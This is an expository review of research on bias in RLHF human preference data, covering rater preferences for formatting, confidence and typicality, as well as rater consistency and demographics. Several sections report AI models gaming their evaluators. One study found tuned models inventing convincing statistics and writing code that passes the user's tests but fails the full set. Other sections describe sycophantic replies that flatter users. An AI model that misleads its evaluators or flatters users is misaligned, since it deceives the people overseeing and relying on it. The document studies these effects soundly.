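The behaviour of tuned models is consistent with this. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models hedged more often than they stressed their certainty, while RLHF models stressed their certainty more often than they hedged. Zhou and colleagues then tested how people interpret such phrases by showing 25 participants hard trivia questions and the opening words of a machine's reply. Participants trusted both emphatic and plain replies nearly 90% of the time, but when the reply hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. An assistant that stops hedging will therefore sound certain, even if it never claims to be.

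Another audit measured a feature that few raters could name. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suspected that raters prefer typical text, because psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which raters scored each answer separately, and kept only pairs whose two answers had the same correctness score. As a measure of typicality they used the probability that a base model gives to an answer. They then fitted the equation

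r = r_true + α log π_start

where r is the helpfulness rating, r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight on typicality. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Equal correctness is not equal quality, however, and the more typical answers may also have been clearer.

This bias has an unusual effect in training, because the feature that raters favour is the starting model's own probability. Putting the equation into the formula for the best tuned assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to

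π_start^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a joke that the starting model told twice as often as an equally useful one becomes four times as common. If α is five times β, the joke becomes 64 times as common. In the extreme case, which researchers call mode collapse, an assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by prompting the assistant for several answers along with their probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can instead be more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the dataset.

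### Seven datasets side by side

All these audits began with a feature that someone already suspected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned the features from the data. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that encodes its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 components, using about four for any one pair. GPT-5 reads pairs in which a component is strongly active and describes what separates the two answers, for example "uses emojis". The team discards any description that fails to predict the component's activity on 300 other pairs. Finally, they regress the choice on each component, controlling for the difference in word count.

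The team applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with correct answers, such as maths problems. The table shows some of the larger or more informative effects in six of them. Each number is the change in an answer's win rate, in percentage points, when the feature moves from the rival answer to that answer, so an effect of 12 here corresponds to 6 in Sharma and colleagues' audit.

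| Dataset and source of the choices | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena: votes by visitors to a public website | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusals (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers | Neutral, non-profane tone (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14); engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM: annotators discussing values and contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversy (−14); asserting definitive opinions (−8) |
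| Community Alignment: annotators with the same instruction as in PRISM | Direct, practical answers (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); stress on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit: upvotes on comments | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10); slang (+7) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: comparisons that include safety | Definitive answers instead of hedging or refusing (+9) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |

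In most of the datasets, raters prefer answers that address the question directly, and they prefer structured formatting to plain paragraphs. A dislike of evasive answers is also common, which helps in interpreting Zhou and colleagues' result. In HH-RLHF, raters marked down responses that expressed uncertainty *instead of* answering. That may be a reasonable judgement about unhelpful replies, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn the simpler rule of never sounding unsure. PRISM's annotators also disliked evasion, but they disliked definitive opinions too, so the preference for direct answers may not extend to contentious subjects.

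Other preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone is a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it is the largest disadvantage among the general features the team compared. Reddit users reward a critical stance that stresses harms, while Community Alignment's annotators penalise it. The sharpest conflict is over refusals. HH-RLHF's raters favour answers that refuse violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's voters penalise refusals more than any other feature the method detected, often choosing toxic or sexual content instead.

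Instructions probably explain some of this. Anthropic asked raters to judge harmlessness in part of HH-RLHF, whereas visitors to LMArena vote on replies to prompts they typed themselves. Someone who has just requested an explicit story is unlikely to vote for a refusal. The rater pool matters too. In Community Alignment, where individual annotators can be followed across many conversations, the team estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs to lists, despite a strong majority preference for lists. How strongly annotators preferred one format over the other varied with age, education and gender. A developer who gave the same instructions to a different mix of people would therefore get a different average.

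But the datasets differ in more than their raters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction and still recorded different kinds of preference, because they offered different answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, which varied in tone and in whether they engaged at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so the options differed in substance but hardly in style. An audit can detect a preference only for features that vary within pairs. So if a preference reverses between two datasets, their choices would train a model differently, but the reversal doesn't show whether the instructions, the people or the answers caused it.

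Many developers pool datasets, so opposite preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably. A few choices can also have a large effect. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, it picked the right answer on only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

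The method also has limitations. On average, its features achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, but the share was 93% on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF. It analyzes answers without their prompts, so it cannot easily detect whether an answer agrees with the user. That could explain why such agreement, the strongest result in Sharma and colleagues' audit, does not appear among the method's features for the same dataset.

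Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues instead asked a language model to propose written principles that would explain raters' choices (*Inverse Constitutional AI*, 2024). Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own and found that 28 of its 50 principles predicted choices significantly, compared with 43 of the 50 features from their method. The principles tended to be broader than the features, and none captured LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

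### Style in the LMArena votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to vote on answers from two unnamed models and ranks models by those votes. The ranking is a Bradley-Terry regression with one strength score per model. In August 2024, *Does Style Matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added four style features to the regression, namely the length of the answer and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, so the models' scores estimate their strength with style held equal.

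A later version also controls for emojis and for how positive the answer sounds. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that length has a coefficient of 0.238 in this version and headers one of 0.029. On the regression's scale, one unit of extra length gives an answer a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival, while one unit of extra headers gives it about a 51% chance. Movva and colleagues' audit found a 19-point effect for formatting, but it treated headings, lists and bold text as a single feature. How auditors divide style into features affects which parts of it seem to matter.

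When LMArena added the controls, the plainer Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok 3 fell, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was later at the centre of a dispute over leaderboard tuning. Harmful votes also affect the ranking. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes most strongly against refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

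Other operators have adopted the same idea. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a public ranking that controls for length, formatting, and loading time, since a user may mark down a good answer that loads slowly. Even with these controls, votes are not a pure measure of quality. Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also be better.

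### Are longer and tidier answers simply better?

Raters may choose longer, tidier answers because these contain more information and make it easier to find. If so, the coefficient for length or formatting reflects good judgement, and a developer who removes this effect makes the assistant worse.

Auditors can test this objection only for the aspects of quality they can measure. If experts check the 1,000 invented pairs for accuracy and adding their scores to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.65 to 0.25, much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for accuracy. Between two equally accurate answers, raters would choose the one with the list 56% of the time, rather than the 66% estimated without accuracy scores. The remaining 0.25 could still reflect clarity, which the experts did not score. Sharma and colleagues' truthfulness label and the matched correctness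 scores in *Verbalized Sampling* reduce the number of innocent explanations in the same way, but some remain possible.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that more preference choices of the same kind would not settle the remaining questions. Settling them requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as counterfactual pairs.

Controlling for a feature can also remove real differences in quality. If longer answers win because they are more complete, a ranking that holds length equal underrates models that give complete answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes this overcorrection in reward models whose developers had curated the training data to eliminate a preference for verbosity. Several of these models now penalise length so heavily that they prefer a concise wrong answer to a longer correct one.

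However, the raters' reasons matter less than the objection suggests for predicting what an assistant will learn, because a reward model learns whatever predicts their choices. In Community Alignment, for example, annotators strongly disfavoured answers that stressed environmental sustainability, although three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found answers that raised sustainability when nobody had asked about it. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting or buying second-hand. The annotators were right to reject that answer, but a reward model trained on thousands of such choices might still mark down sustainability when a user does ask about it. Developers can use an audit to spot that risk in advance.

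### How little is open to inspection

Outsiders can run these audits only on published data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent sets of human preferences released for models are Nvidia's HelpSteer series. One reason so little is released is cost, since developers spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on this data. Suppliers' standard contracts also often forbid releasing it. Many smaller teams collect no human ratings and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

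Most audits describe datasets whose influence on any released assistant is unknown. HH-RLHF is a partial exception, because Sharma and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or with its staff, could report that it helped train Claude 2's reward model. That reward model was also trained on other human ratings and on AI feedback, and their regression covered neither.

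## What experiments on raters find

Unlike an auditor, who works with existing answers, an experimenter can change one property of an answer, or show two groups of people different versions, and measure how much their judgements change. Random assignment then rules out many of the explanations other than rater bias that an audit leaves open. Most published experiments are less realistic, though, because they rely on people recruited for a study, whereas contractors make many of the choices that train commercial assistants.

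### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in one version and cautiously and uncertainly in another, while a third version had no such instruction. Crowd workers recruited through Prolific marked the answers for errors. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

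| Wording of the answer | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three versions by number of errors in exactly the wrong order. They reported the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest, and hardly any in the assertive ones. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, so these are not true counterfactual pairs. This is less of a problem because the workers' reports for each version are compared with the researchers' own error count for that version. The small sample is a bigger weakness. If the researchers divided their 300 answers evenly among all the styles they tested, each of their percentages is based on about 60 answers and at most 15 errors.

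Long words and technical terms did not make answers seem more accurate, although Hosking and colleagues had also suspected they would. Crowd raters marked errors at about the same rate in simple and complex language (5.1% and 4.4%), and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex answers.

The instructions asked workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median wage of just over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look things up.

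Errors that raters notice may still have little effect on overall scores. In a separate test on 900 answers, one group of workers marked errors and another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreporting the request lowered it much less. As an attention check, the researchers also included answers to a different request. Workers scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression seems to have affected how workers judged accuracy.

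### Words that chatbots overuse

Chat assistants are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked whether raters' choices could be responsible. They had the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. From the base version to the chat version, the verb "underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words to 125, and "nuanced" rose from fewer than 1 to 51. The two versions differ in other training besides human feedback, so this comparison cannot show what caused the increases.

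Juzek and Ward had the chat model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. For each abstract, they paired the version that had the most overused words with the one that had the fewest, matched the two for length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest difference. They excluded versions containing the most notorious words, including "delve", because many readers now dislike them. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, where developers often recruit raters, and 90% of them were from Africa. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, 4,039 of a possible 8,000 choices remained. Participants picked the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

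Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% result as a highly significant preference, but their statistics support it less strongly. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20 choices and all the choices were about the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, but its reported significance level comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 50% is within the margin of error.

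A real preference of this size would still matter. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, and tuning with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the wordier style by 2.6. Participants chose the richer version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does. They leave open whether any preference comes from the raters' age or dialect, or from skimming unfamiliar text and treating certain words as a sign of quality.

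### Judging answers that training has made persuasive

Raters often judge answers from a model already trained on earlier ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged the same model's output before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Participants did not know which version of the model they were judging and were paid more for correct decisions.

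| Task and what the model was rewarded for | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after tuning | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading: a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming: passing two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

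Tuning raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. In the second row, participants did worse after tuning than they would have by tossing a coin. Participants put at least as much effort into checking the tuned model. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The tuned model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test a participant wrote but failed the full set.

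In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters cannot check everything either, but their paper does not mention this limit.

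Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Arena votes with the full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups, although they found that the software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

Their critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading, but it does not affect the measurements of the participants. When a model had learned to sound right but lacked what it needed to answer correctly, paid, attentive readers approved about two thirds of its wrong answers. A developer could create the same conditions by accident, for instance by asking raters to judge documents too long for anyone to read.

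### Advice that takes the user's side

The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' test of sycophancy judged misconceptions that they did not hold themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people with a personal stake. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that treated their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

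People who received the affirming reply felt more in the right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they thought more highly of the advice. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives figures for how they judged the advice in the live chat and one of the imagined disputes. In both, participants rated the affirming replies 9% higher in quality (about half a point on a seven-point scale), trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

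Participants did not appear to recognise the flattery. They called the affirming chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system instead of a person did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A warmer or more mechanical style had no significant effect on these either.

The live chat has an important limit as a measure of rater bias, because the alternative to the affirming model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, so their low ratings of that model may have been fair. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have scored as well as the affirming one. The imagined disputes are a better test, because outside opinion held that the user was wrong. Participants also saw only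 one reply each, whereas RLHF raters usually compare two side by side, which may make one-sidedness easier to spot.

The design is closer to the thumbs-up button, where a person also judges a single reply and has an interest in the verdict.

### Are the answers preferences at all?

All these experiments assume that participants have a preference, which some feature of the answer then distorts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political survey question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have made one up because someone asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

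Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two datasets in which the same person had scored similar items on a scale of 0 to 100. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM's ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 240 of 673 were.

The PluriHarms count probably overstates how inconsistent raters are. In four of its seven pairs of prompts, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other, so a person who scored them accordingly could count as inconsistent. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test, and 16.7% of their paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

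The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing annotators, but the results section gives it as the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

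Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters err in one direction, making the labels too lenient. The scale could also explain this pattern, because someone who scores nearly every harmful prompt between 90 and 100 has no room for a 15-point gap. Severe raters will therefore look consistent whether or not they are careful. The dataset has no independent measure of harm that could show which group was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

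Their more general argument is about what a developer should do with an unstable answer, and it depends on the cause. They distinguish four cases:

- A non-attitude carries no information about values, and the developer should discard it or give it little weight. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. Better question design could help here.
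- A measurement artefact comes from the task, as when a rater misreads an answer. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference stays broadly stable over time and across wordings, and is suitable for training.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These shares are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases and their definition of a non-attitude depends partly on the content being too trivial to have a view on.

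One defense of current practice is that unstable answers still contain information. If someone picks answer A on 75% of occasions, that is a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula is designed to represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object when the variation depends on something a model should not learn, such as answer order or prompt wording. They also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that low effort does not fully explain them.

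Pairwise choices may also be steadier than these scores. A person who feels generous one day may add 20 points to every score, which doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher. The study therefore raises a reasonable doubt about RLHF data, but it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in that data. If they are common, raters would more often choose based on surface features such as length and tone.

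Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret a label. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting can each be consistent, but the dataset records their judgements under the same label.

### Distress as a possible influence

A rater's judgements could also vary with their own condition. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's rater-state hypothesis holds that distressing work shifts what raters prefer. They expect raters under sustained strain to favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally, and that delay practical suggestions or referrals. The effect should be strongest on prompts about grief, abuse or loneliness and close to zero on factual questions, whereas a general preference for warmth would show up on all prompts.

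The most direct test would follow individual raters and check whether they increasingly favour validating replies as their exposure to disturbing material builds up. This requires records that only developers and their suppliers hold. The public part of the audit plan examines models instead. It gives each model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories, and measures features such as how soon validation appears and the ratio of validation to practical redirection. A planned pilot would apply these measures to three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model.

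No results exist yet, and even a successful pilot could not confirm the hypothesis, because it tests the measuring instrument. GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons, so any change at that stage could reflect GPT-4o's tendencies. The existing evidence is indirect. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and psychologists have found that mood affects judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers is limited. The repeated PRISM scores show that one person's ratings can change between occasions, which the hypothesis requires, but not why. A controlled experiment could compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, though it would need careful ethical review.

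### How well study participants stand in for professional raters

Professional raters may be more accurate than these participants. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors and gave them written instructions, whereas Juzek and Ward's participants received a short introduction and were asked which text they preferred overall. Of the 400 participants, 158 failed the attention checks. These participants' preferences may exaggerate how much careful raters rely on surface features, but they may also understate it, because random clicking pulls every result towards 50%.

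Other differences may lead these experiments to understate the errors of developers' raters. In the reading task, Wen and colleagues paid twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. Developers often pay by the example, and most of what their raters judge has no answer key. Study participants also worked only briefly, for 12 or 20 minutes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and about three hours on average in Wen and colleagues'. None of these studies can show how judgements change over months, when raters may learn the guidelines better but also tire or settle into shortcuts.

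There is little evidence on how expertise affects raters. Hosking and colleagues checked the uninstructed answers themselves and found several times as many factual errors as their crowd workers did, so closer checking can clearly reveal more. But their advantage could have come from knowledge, time or motivation. Wen and colleagues' experienced readers still misjudged over 40% of answers before any tuning, but the study did not compare people of different ability.

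The time limit is a likelier explanation for those mistakes. Participants had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. More time should therefore help on this task, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Even without a time limit, people missed many critical errors in the summary experiment that Casper and colleagues cite.

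Hosking and colleagues suggest that a trained, well-motivated pool of raters would reduce the biases they found, but they did not test this. Their data do show that instructions change judgements. When workers had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, nearly all of those errors affected the score more than when other workers simply rated quality. Detailed guidelines can therefore direct raters' attention to accuracy, and presumably away from anything the guidelines leave out.

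Developers could measure much of this in their own raters by giving them some pairs twice, in a different order or with the tone changed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding a small set of repeated items for this purpose. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because raters rarely see the same answer twice in the more widely used RLHF datasets, which prevents outside researchers from running this check on them.

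## What surveys of raters find

A few developers have surveyed the people whose ratings trained their models, asking about age, gender, education and nationality. OpenAI and Anthropic collected the answers anonymously, so nobody can link them to particular ratings to see whether different groups teach a model different things.

### Who the raters were

Ouyang and colleagues received survey replies from 19 of the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) surveyed two groups of crowd workers who rated answers for Anthropic. One group was about 30 "select" workers who received tasks regularly. The other was larger and mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke the model into harmful answers. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. For *OpenAssistant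 Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) invited them to a survey through the project's Discord chat server.

| Raters | Replies | Gender | Age | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 | 50% male, 44% female | 74% under 35 | 89% |
| Anthropic's select workers | 28 | 54% male, 46% female | 46% under 35 | 71% |
| Anthropic's other workers | 115 | 47% male, 52% female | 25% under 35 | 64% |
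| OpenAssistant volunteers | 270 | 89% male | Median 26 | Wide range of education |

About half of OpenAI's respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. Stiennon and colleagues reported that the raters for OpenAI's summarisation project, two years earlier, were more likely to be White and American, so one company's pool can change a lot between projects. Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States because spot checks had suggested that an international pool produced worse data, though it did not study this systematically. DeepMind's raters for its chatbot Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that 54% were women and 81% were White.

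Some of these percentages are based on very few people. The InstructGPT nationality figures are consistent with 18 replies, so the 22% who were Filipino would be four people. Depending on the nationalities of the other 22 or so contractors, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. OpenAssistant's 270 replies came from about 2% of its more than 13,500 volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that active contributors were more likely to respond.

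The surveys also count each rater once, although raters who contribute more data have more influence on the model. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic picked about half of its select workers from these 20, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. It hired the other half through Upwork. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of some 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. A few heavy users also contributed much of OpenAssistant's data, and Kilcher and colleagues expect the dataset to over-represent those users' values.

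### Nvidia's specialists

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data supplier Scale AI, up from 200 for the original HelpSteer. They were fluent in English but had no particular expertise in coding, so the team removed prompts in other languages and most prompts containing code from the dataset.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for coding questions, and fluency in the language for multilingual questions, which covered 13 languages. Of the raters of general questions, 57% were in the United States, 17% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Canada. The coding raters were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in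 Egypt. The largest shares of multilingual raters were in China (13%), South Korea (7%) and Taiwan (6%).

These figures allow a rough check on whether location affects how firmly people judge. The raters of general questions and those of coding questions lived in very different places, but both groups usually called one answer clearly better. The multilingual raters more often called it only slightly better. The team suspects the supplier made the difference. Scale AI managed the first two groups and may have trained them to give stronger verdicts, while a company called Translated managed the multilingual one.

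The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. They came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, but so did the coding prompts. Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data also contain many mild preferences, although Scale AI supplied those raters, so neither the supplier nor the source of the prompts explains the whole pattern.

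### Linking each rating to a person

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) links individual ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. Its 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. They include samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The whole sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

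*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses these data, describes the procedure. Participants first answered questions about their background and values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then typed their own prompt and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The rest of the conversation used only the model they rated highest, which gave two replies at each turn.

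Because participants wrote their own prompts, a difference between two groups' ratings may come from what they asked instead of how they judged. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by having many people rate the same chatbot conversations. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes its raters as demographically balanced and says they assessed harm, bias, misinformation, political content and violations of safety policy. DICES keeps the distribution of votes within each age, gender and ethnic group, so researchers can see where groups disagree about a conversation. However, it covers safety judgements, not choices between two helpful answers.

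### How much a person's group explains

Individuals differ widely on what they want from a model. When PRISM's participants scored the importance of value alignment from 0 to 100, the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26. Suppose two equally large groups differed by 10 points on such a question. Group membership would then explain

(10/2)² / 26² ≈ 4%

of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. A random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group only about 61% of the time. Knowing someone's group would be little help in predicting that person's answer.

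A 10-point difference between two groups of raters could affect what a model learns. If the higher-scoring group grew from 50% to 90% of the raters, the average would rise by 4 points, and hiring more people in the same proportions would not bring it back down. Differences between individuals average out only if enough people take part. The standard error of the average is 0.8 points with 1,000 equally active raters, compared with 5.8 for 20. In a dataset dominated by 20 people, as Anthropic's was at one stage, which individuals signed up could matter more than which groups they belonged to.

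Some recent data support the view that demographics matter little. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each of a large set of everyday scenarios by choosing the better of two actions. People of different nationalities, age groups and genders chose the action that expressed a given trait at similar rates. However, most of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and similar overall rates can hide disagreement, since two groups could each choose such actions half the time but never in the same scenarios.

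Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predict how inconsistent a rater is. In both PRISM and PluriHarms, adding these traits to a statistical model explained hardly any more of the variation. In PluriHarms, the theme of the prompt explained more of the variation than the identity of the rater. A developer therefore could not screen out unreliable raters by demographic group. These results are about raters' consistency and provide little evidence about which answers they favour. Movva and colleagues did find that groups differed in how strongly they preferred lists to paragraphs.

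### How a majority vote erases a minority

OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the second group of raters, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. These rates do not reveal why people disagree. If every rater independently picks the more popular answer with probability p, two raters agree with probability

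p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% between raters implies that they choose the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The same agreement rate would result if every rater chose the other answer at random 16% of the time, or if 16% of raters always preferred it.

The difference matters when a developer combines votes. Suppose users mention that they are fasting for religious reasons, and the assistant drafts one reply with a joke about hunger and one without. In a large pool of raters, 80% always prefer the reply with the joke, and 20%, who fast themselves, always prefer the plain reply. The developer shows each pair to five randomly chosen raters and records the majority's choice. The plain reply wins only if at least three of the five are raters who fast, which happens in 5.8% of pairs.

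If the developer had instead asked one rater per pair, the plain reply would have won 20% of the time. The majority vote therefore raises the reward gap in favour of the joke from log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to log(0.942/0.058), or 2.79. An assistant that initially gave each reply half the time, tuned with β = 1, would tell the joke 94% of the time instead of 80%.

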